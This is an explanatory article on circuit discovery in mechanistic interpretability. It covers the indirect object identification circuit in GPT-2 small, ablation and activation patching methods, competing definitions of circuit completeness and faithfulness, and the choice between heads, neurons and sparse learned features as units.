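# How circuit discovery methods select features, and whether the circuits they find are complete

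## Circuits, features and how components are tested

Circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the parts of a trained neural network that produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation into steps a person can follow. Because training, rather than a programmer, sets a network's parameters, engineers know every arithmetic operation in a language model but still cannot say why those operations lead to a given answer. According to Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components*, this makes failures hard to diagnose and fix, and makes it hard to certify that a model is safe. A circuit is a small subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher proposes as responsible for one behaviour.

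### The transformer as a graph

Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. In between, the model keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text and revises it layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision at position *i* in layer *l* as

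$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here *h* is the vector, *a* is the output of the layer's attention heads and *f* is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. The running sum *h* is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, "attending" most to those with the largest weights, and brings a transformed version of their content to the current position.

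Since heads and MLPs only add to the stream, a head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 3 wrote, despite the five layers between them. This makes it natural to draw the model as a computational graph, in which each head and each MLP is a node and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. Its graph has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail used by one well-known search algorithm, according to the review of methods in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

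A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Anyone who proposes a circuit is making a causal claim, which researchers can test directly by disabling the complement (everything outside the circuit) and checking whether the behaviour persists. The test has to replace the outputs of the disabled parts with other values, and the choice of values affects the result.

### The indirect object circuit

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the paper calls the task indirect object identification, or IOI. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, describes IOI as the most replicated task in the field.

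Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their target, the quantity the circuit had to explain, was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 examples, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Using the difference excludes any component that raises both logits equally, such as one that only makes a name likely at this point in the sentence.

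A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found carries out roughly this procedure with 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
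| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are out of action |

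Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which alters a component's effect only along chosen paths, to find three heads that directly raised the logit difference, and called these heads name movers. They then looked for the heads that influence where the name movers attend, then for the heads that feed into those, and so on back toward the input.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check for missed copies, they disabled all three name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger loss from removing the same three heads, 0.28 from a starting difference of 2.57, or about 11%, but this is still far less than the heads' role would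 suggest. The number of backups depends partly on the cutoff. Wang and colleagues kept the eight heads outside the other classes whose effect after the removal exceeded 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like regular name movers; two others copy both names about equally, and two favour the subject. It is uncertain why the model has backups. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages robustness to their loss.

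With every other head disabled but all of the MLPs still running, the 26 heads retain 87% of the logit difference. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task. So the MLPs contribute something that the circuit, which includes only heads, does not describe.

### Three ways to switch a component off

Ablation means replacing a component's activation, the numbers it outputs on a given input, with something uninformative. The three common versions differ in what they replace the activation with.

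Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the easiest kind of ablation to carry out, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later layers may depend on the component's average output as a constant offset, and zero ablation removes that offset along with the information of interest. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This erases whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to compute. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. The mean may also be unlike any output the component actually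 produces. Makou and colleagues illustrate this with points on a circle, whose average lies at the centre, where there are no points.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it produces on a different input. This ensures that the component can actually produce the replacement value, but a researcher has to construct suitable paired inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) credits Chan and colleagues with the argument for this method, which is that replacing activations with zeros or means pushes the model too far from activations that could actually occur. The resampled value can still conflict with the activations around it, which reflect the original sentence.

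### Patching in two directions

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose we want to test one name mover, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), at the last word of the example sentence. The clean prompt is the usual one, with Mary and John. A corrupted prompt keeps the grammar but changes the names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

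In noising, the experimenter first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the output of head 9.9. The experimenter then runs the model on the clean prompt, replacing the head's normal output with the saved one and letting all later layers compute as usual. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is compared with its value in an untouched clean run. A drop means the head's normal output was necessary to maintain the behaviour, at least with the rest of the model as it was. Noising a component is the same as resampling ablation.

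In denoising, the experimenter instead saves the head's output on the clean prompt and inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt. The corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so it gives no basis for favouring either name. If the model now scores "Mary" above "John", the head's clean output was sufficient to restore some of the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a denoising result does not imply the corresponding noising result, or vice versa. A clean activation from a late layer already reflects the computation in earlier layers. Restoring the name movers' clean outputs can bring back "Mary" while the S-inhibition heads are still corrupted, because those outputs were saved from a run in which the S-inhibition heads worked normally. Denoising may therefore identify a cross-section of the circuit that is enough to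 produce the answer from that point on, but miss much of what lies upstream. Noising can miss components too, and the best-known case involves the backup heads.

Patching in either direction reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt changes "John gave" to "Mary gave", a name still occurs twice. A component that detects only repetition then produces the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, and the circuit can omit it because of the choice of prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what individual components do, and a wide range of changes for confirming that a proposed circuit covers everything the task needs.

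### Neurons, superposition and learned features

A head or an MLP is a large unit, and we can know that one matters without knowing what information it carries. Neurons are smaller, but many appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. A common example is a neuron in an image model that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a pattern of activity across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a toy example in which two neurons encode five concepts. "Dog" is 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, while "apple" is 1 and 0.5. Neither neuron has a meaning by itself. Concepts can interfere with each other, since the patterns for two concepts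 present together can add up to the pattern for a third. Superposition works if few concepts are present at once.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to try to undo this packing. Each is a small auxiliary network, or dictionary, trained on the activations of the model being studied. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes what an activation contains by reconstructing it as a sum of a few directions, called learned features, chosen from a very large set. Training penalises the use of many features at once, in the hope that each will come to represent a single concept. A transcoder also uses sparse learned features, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. It can therefore substitute for a step of the model's computation, which makes it easier to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. Neither method is exact, and the part of an activation that a dictionary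 fails to reproduce is missing from the description.

Researchers now disagree about how much neurons need this treatment. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for arbitrary packing. He says the neuron for cats and cars detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he estimates roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Separately, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues,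 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that understanding some of what a neuron does is far from a guarantee of understanding all of it.

### Two choices, and the cost of an omission

Every circuit discovery method involves choosing a type of component and deciding which components of that type to keep. Wang and colleagues chose attention heads and kept those with large enough effects under patching. Another team could describe the same behaviour in terms of neurons or learned features and rank them by a different score. Either choice can leave out part of the computation. A circuit made only of attention heads doesn't describe what the MLPs do, and a cut-off on individual effects would have excluded the backup name movers if the researchers had not first disabled the regular ones.

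Such losses may be tolerable for someone who only wants a rough idea of how a model does a task, but they are more serious for someone who wants to change the model. If an engineer took the three name movers to be the whole copying mechanism and deleted them to stop the model from naming the indirect object, the behaviour would remain almost intact. Gong and colleagues argue more generally that a circuit can be faithful to the undisturbed model but incomplete under the intervention a researcher uses to test it.

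Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model rated the wrong name more likely in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John, the name already repeated, gave an error rate of only 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand the mechanism behind these errors. An auditor could use a circuit in the same way to find some faults, but to rule out others, the auditor would also need to know what the components outside the circuit can do on inputs that were not used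 to find it.

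## What it means for a circuit to be complete

Informally, a circuit is complete if it contains every part of the network that contributes to the behaviour. Researchers measure this in several ways and use the same name for most of them, so two circuits described as complete may have passed very different tests. Wang and colleagues devised the strictest test because a circuit can perform a task well and still omit heads that the model can use, such as the backup name movers.

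### The knockout test

Suppose a model has two identical, separate routes to the right answer and succeeds if either one works. A circuit that contains only the first route performs as well as the whole model. To expose the omission, we have to disable the first route in both the circuit and the model. The circuit then fails, while the model still gets the right answer through the second route.

Wang and colleagues use this example to motivate a general test. Let *F(C)* be the average logit difference after ablating everything outside circuit *C*, and let *F(M)* be the average for the full model. For any subset *K* of the circuit, the incompleteness score is

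$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where the backslash means "without". The circuit is complete if this gap is small for every possible *K*. When *K* is empty, the score simply compares the intact circuit with the intact model. For the IOI circuit that gap is 0.46, the 13% of the logit difference that the circuit fails to retain.

Each extra component doubles the number of subsets. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on a sample of sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes completeness as the closest proxy for whether a circuit implements the same algorithm as the model, but computationally intractable. In practice, researchers can test only some of the subsets.

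Wang and colleagues tested ten random subsets of heads, each class of heads in turn, and ten subsets built by a greedy search that chose heads one by one to maximize the gap. The random subsets and the classes gave only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the circuit's own 87% is a coincidence). The subsets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

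A smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers matched the intact model more closely than the full circuit did, with a gap of only 0.1. But removing heads at random or one class at a time readily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. The greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Adding the extra heads therefore fixed the omissions that the simpler tests can detect, but not the worst ones.

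### Faithfulness and the removal score

Many later papers replace the search over subsets with a single test, which removes the whole circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this change to concern that testing too few subsets gives an unreliable answer.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and Arora and colleagues use the same pair of formulas. Let *m(C)* be the average value of the target after ablating the complement, *m(M)* its value in the full model, and *m(∅)* its value after ablating every component under study. Then

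$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{removal score} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Subtracting *m(∅)* corrects for any preference the model still has between the answers when all of these components are ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a removal score of 0.

Both papers call the second quantity completeness, even though a more complete circuit gets a lower score. Chen and colleagues reverse the scale by measuring how far the output moves when they remove the circuit, so a higher score is better. Makou and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after removal, but call the measure necessity. That accuracy was 0% for 69 of their 75 circuits and at most 0.44% for the others.

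Faithfulness corresponds to the knockout test with *K* empty, and the removal score corresponds to the test with *K* as the whole circuit. A circuit can pass at both extremes and still fail for some *K* in between. For example, suppose an IOI circuit includes the name movers and the S-inhibition heads but omits the backups. The backups probably depend on the S-inhibition heads for information about which name to avoid, so removing the whole circuit would disable them too, and the removal score would look good. Removing only the name movers would expose the omission, because the backups would take over in the full model but the circuit has no backups.

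### An additive example

Suppose four components contribute 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to a logit difference of 4.0, and ablating all four brings it to zero. A circuit made of the first two has a faithfulness of (2.0 + 1.2) / 4.0 = 0.8. Removing those two leaves a logit difference of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the removal score is 0.8 / 4.0 = 0.2.

The scores add up to 1, and in an additive network they always will. If component *i* contributes *a<sub>i</sub>* whatever the others do, then

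$$\text{faithfulness} + \text{removal score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} a_i}{\sum_i a_i} + \frac{\sum_{i \notin C} a_i}{\sum_i a_i} = 1$$

In that case the removal score tells us nothing that we could not have worked out from faithfulness.

Now suppose the third component is a partial backup for the first, and its contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.7 when the first is missing. Faithfulness is still 0.8, because measuring it means ablating the third component. But removing the circuit now leaves 1.7 + 0.3 = 2.0, so the removal score is 0.5 and the sum is 1.3. A sum above 1 suggests redundancy between the circuit and its complement.

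A sum below 1 suggests that components on the two sides depend on each other. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They needed around 1,500 neurons to retain half of the behaviour, but ablating a few hundred eliminated it. This could not happen in an additive network, where removing neurons that account for less than half of the behaviour would leave more than half of it intact. A low removal score is therefore fairly weak evidence that a circuit contains everything important, because removing one indispensable part can be enough to produce a low score.

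### Attribution and coverage

Completeness has a separate meaning in attribution theory, which studies how to divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs or components. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats completeness as an axiom requiring the attribution scores to add up to the difference between the network's output on the actual input *x* and its output on a neutral baseline *x′*.

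$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Here *F* is the network's output and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the score of input *i*. The paper's method, integrated gradients, satisfies the axiom by adding up the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that the same property is called efficiency in the theory of sharing costs and gains.

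This rule ensures that the scores account for the whole output, but not that any selected subset can reproduce it. One example in Sundararajan and colleagues uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline sets both numbers to 0, and the actual input sets them to 1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients assigns the entire increase to the first number, so the scores add up to the full change. But if we treat the first number as a one-component circuit and return the second to its baseline, the output is the smaller of 1 and 0, which is 0, so the circuit's faithfulness is also 0.

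The same paper can use both meanings. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for the removal score when they evaluate circuits, and also for the property that their attribution method conserves the total score from one layer to the next. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two, describing its exact decomposition as an accounting identity that does not test faithfulness. It also uses "completeness" in another sense, to mean that the selected heads still perform their function on prompts not used to select them.

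Graph completeness and replacement scores measure how much of the traced influence in a graph of learned features passes through features rather than error nodes. Researchers can compute these scores without removing anything from the model.

### Minimality and sparsity

The full network passes every test of completeness but explains nothing, so researchers also want circuits to be small. Sparsity refers to a circuit's size, usually measured as the fraction of the network's edges it keeps. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary.

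What counts as unnecessary depends on the test. If a researcher drops every component whose removal leaves faithfulness unchanged, the backup name movers are likely to go. Wang and colleagues avoided this by asking whether each component *v* matters after the removal of some other set *K*:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

A component belongs in the circuit if at least one choice of *K* makes this difference large. For a backup head, a suitable *K* would include the regular name movers. Every component in the IOI circuit met this criterion, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though several barely met it.

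*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four strengths of minimality, all relative to a chosen standard of faithfulness. A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks the circuit. In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any set of components does. A cardinally minimal circuit is one for which no valid circuit has fewer components. A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary components if their effects cancel out. For example, if one component adds 0.6 to the target and another subtracts 0.6, removing either one changes the result, but removing both does not.

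All four definitions favour leaving parts out of the circuit, so minimality conflicts with completeness. In the model with two identical routes, the smallest faithful circuit contains only one route, but a complete circuit must contain both. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that maximum faithfulness requires only one edge from each redundant group, so a search that also favours small circuits is biased towards discarding the rest.

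The standard benchmark has the same bias. In *MIB* (2025), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues score discovery methods by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. With *f(C<sub>k</sub>)* as the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion *k* of the edges, their two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

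The first measure, the integrated circuit performance ratio, gives better scores to methods that find components which help with the task. The second, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how closely the circuit matches the model, so a circuit scores worse if it outperforms the model by leaving out components that make the correct answer less likely. Neither measure involves removing the circuit, so a method's score doesn't drop if it misses a backup component that becomes active only when the circuit is removed.

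It is harder to say how often the goals conflict in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer. The final set of 189 heads, on its own, did better than the intact model.

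### How the choice of ablation changes the scores

Every score so far depends on how the experimenter disables components. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six decisions this requires, including which value to substitute for the original activation, which token positions to change, and whether to disable whole nodes or single edges. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same decisions.

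"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" retested the IOI circuit under different settings. Ablating edges rather than nodes raised its faithfulness score substantially. The score was lower when resample ablation replaced mean ablation, and when the test didn't distinguish between token positions. Some combinations of settings gave scores above 100% or below 0%, compared with the published 87%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

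The score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave much higher scores for the IOI circuit. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit and the model can behave differently on many prompts even when the average is good.

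Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so no single setting gives the true score. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the edge appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes the information and makes the edge appear essential. Both results are correct, because the two ablations test slightly different things. When the researchers matched the reference circuit to the ablation used in the search, all three discovery algorithms they tried recovered it perfectly.

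A circuit can be complete under one ablation and incomplete under another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies models trained to have few connections, reports that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching. This is probably because patching misses components that respond the same way to both of the prompts it compares.

The value that replaces a component's output can itself damage the model's predictions. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, which removes the information a component carried, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information in its place. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that least damages the model's predictions. For the median component on the IOI task, the loss under this method was 11% of that under zero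 ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods therefore came from the replacement value. The method also produces smaller circuits with lower loss, which improves sparsity and faithfulness, but these circuits can still omit backup components that are inactive in normal use.

More recent work confirms that these choices matter, sometimes more than in the IOI case. Makou and colleagues compared two ways of testing the edges that their searches selected most consistently. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only those edges, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing edge of the components involved, which they describe as the usual practice. The difference reached 0.85 in the largest model, so the usual test could make a very incomplete set of edges look almost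 faithful.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found its circuits by resampling and then tested some of them with mean ablation. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, circuits in two models fell to 0.00 accuracy, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. The replacement value also affects the search for missing parts. When Gong and colleagues ranked possible backup heads by ablating them one at a time, the ranking scored between 0.60 and 0.75 depending on the value used, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

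Some results depend less on the type of ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, removed circuits of attention heads and MLPs from five models on six tasks, and the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. To account for the damage that any ablation causes, they also compared each removal with the removal of a random set of the same size and type. For circuits found with one common method, the average excess damage, as a share of the model's original accuracy, was 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. These results may differ from the earlier findings because removing a circuit ablates a small part of the model, while measuring faithfulness means ablating nearly everything else. *Circuit Condensation* reports a pattern consistent with this, in which sensitivity to the type of ablation grows with the number of ablated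 edges. If so, removal scores should be easier to compare across papers than faithfulness scores, though Li and Subramani did not test resampling.

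## The units a circuit is written in: heads, neurons and learned features

A circuit's scores also depend on the units it is built from. We could describe the same behaviour with a few dozen attention heads, a few hundred neurons or a hundred learned features, but these counts are not comparable because a head does far more computation than a neuron. The choice of unit also affects what a circuit can omit. A circuit of heads may contain all the right parts without showing what they compute, and a circuit of learned features may lose information before the search for components begins.

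| Unit | What one unit is | Training needed beforehand | What a circuit in these units leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head or whole layer | A large block with many uses | None | Which use matters here, and what information the block passes on |
| MLP neuron | One number computed inside an MLP | None | The work of attention, and often the meaning of weak activations |
| SAE feature | A direction in the activation at one place in the model | A dictionary for each place | Reconstruction error, and how the weights turn one feature into another |
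| Transcoder feature | One step from an MLP's input to its output | A dictionary for each layer, or one that spans all layers | Reconstruction error, and why attention looks where it does |
| Weight component | A piece of a weight matrix that reads one direction and writes another | Usually a decomposition of each matrix | Whatever part of the matrix the pieces fail to reproduce |

### Heads and whole layers

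GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so a researcher can ablate each one separately without training anything. But *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) objects that components this large play many unrelated roles in different texts. A head that copies "Mary" in one sentence may do something different in a recipe or a line of code.

A single computation can also be spread across several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the attention weights of a small model into simpler pieces and found that the pieces typically span several heads. In that model, several heads jointly attend to the previous token, a role filled by two heads in the IOI circuit. A circuit made of whole heads would have to include all of them, along with everything else they do.

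### The sparse feature circuits pipeline

Marks and colleagues wanted smaller units that people could read. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, giving each SAE 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. An SAE rewrites an activation *x* as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is how active that feature is, *b* is a constant and *ε(x)* is the error. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Because the error is defined as whatever the features miss, the two sides are always equal. The features and errors can therefore serve as nodes in the model's own computational graph without changing its output. The discovery procedure then has four steps.

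1. Run the model on two inputs that call for different answers, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and store the activation of every feature and error at every token position.
2. Estimate how much the target would change if each node took its value from the other input. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, which estimates this for many nodes at once.
3. Average the estimates over the examples, and keep every node whose effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.
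4. Estimate the effects of the edges between nodes in a similar way, and apply a second threshold.

The benchmark tests subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the model continues "The parents" and should prefer "are" to "is". In "The athlete that the managers", the next verb is inside the relative clause and has to agree with "managers". In "The athlete that the managers like", the relative clause is complete, so the next verb has to agree with "athlete". The fourth kind separates subject and verb with a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each input has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

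Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Crowdworkers also rated the features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons. But the difference in size is partly due to how nodes are counted, because a neuron is a single number while an error node is an entire vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and tested their circuits without error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the MLPs and attention layers did less damage. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier components tend to respond to particular words that may not appear in the held-out sentences.

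Raising the threshold until 86 nodes remained made the circuit for agreement across a relative clause small enough to label by hand. The nodes fit a sensible explanation in which one pathway detects the main subject's number and promotes matching verbs, while the other uses features that detect the start of the clause to carry the number to the clause's end. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so this readable circuit left out most of the behaviour.

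### Why it matters which neurons we count

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including the coordinates of an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues argue that this made neurons look worse than they are, and that researchers should use the coordinates inside the MLP instead. A simple MLP computes

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x) \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,h$$

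Here *x* is the input, *h* contains the MLP activations and *m* is the output that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The function *σ* acts on each coordinate separately. It is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The coordinates of *h* form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages concepts to line up with them. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changed the result, so the computation depends on the axes. The coordinates of *m* are not privileged, because we could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that does the same thing.

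This could explain why circuits built from *m* are so large. One neuron in *h* usually affects nearly every coordinate of *m*, so a circuit that needs one neuron from *h* may need thousands of coordinates from *m*. Arora and colleagues offer the privileged basis as a hypothesis, and their experiments on circuit size are consistent with it.

### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues ran the agreement benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M. For each of the four tasks, they ranked components on 300 pairs of inputs and kept the highest-ranked ones. They replaced the rest with their mean activations and measured faithfulness and the removal score on 40 held-out pairs. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes, using either the model's own coordinates or public SAEs with eight features per dimension. As in the original pipeline, the SAE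 circuits could include error nodes.

With integrated gradients, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to another attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness and removal scores. MLP activations also did well when the method used only the original inputs, without the inputs paired with them. Additional experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

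Only MLP neurons could be removed in this test, so the attention heads kept working normally and the 200 neurons did not perform the task alone. Wang and colleagues ablated heads and left the MLPs running. Each circuit therefore describes only the MLPs' or the heads' part of the computation and relies on the other part.

The connections are also less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible edges per example, and needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. A list of 200 important neurons is short enough to inspect, but it leaves out how they interact.

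Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the model trained to follow instructions answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons, after the researchers had manually excluded 12 others. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

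This is good evidence that individual neurons can represent recognisable steps of reasoning. But the explanation covers 23 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. This trade-off between comprehensiveness and ease of interpretation resembles the one in the 86-node feature circuit, even though neurons have no reconstruction error.

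### Why transcoders can still come out ahead

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, viewed neurons less favourably. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. This shortens many circuits, because one feature can represent a signal that several successive layers pass along or reinforce. Their dictionaries had up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

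They then replaced all of the small model's MLPs with transcoder features. With the largest dictionary, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The baseline used the model's own neurons but set every activation below a threshold to zero. Strong activations are usually easier to interpret than weak ones, so raising the threshold makes the remaining neurons more readable but removes more of the computation. Transcoders beat these thresholded neurons on both interpretability and coverage.

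Arora and colleagues object that this comparison doesn't show what transcoders add. Ameisen and colleagues could have kept all the neurons and run their usual tracing method on them, but they didn't report doing so. They do say that their method can still produce useful insights when neurons replace transcoders.

The two sets of results can both be right because they come from different tests. Thresholding discards a neuron when its activation is weak, whereas Arora and colleagues discard it when its estimated effect on the task is small. Many weak activations may add up to something important, and a weak activation can also matter by itself. Ameisen and colleagues needed units that could reproduce a model's predictions on varied text, while the agreement benchmark requires only enough neurons to distinguish singular from plural in sentences with a fixed structure. Arora and colleagues also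 compared neurons with SAE features rather than transcoder features, and counted how many units each circuit needed rather than asking people how readable the units were. Neurons may therefore be enough to locate a narrow computation, while transcoder features are easier to read across a wide range of text.

### The 2026 debate about readable neurons

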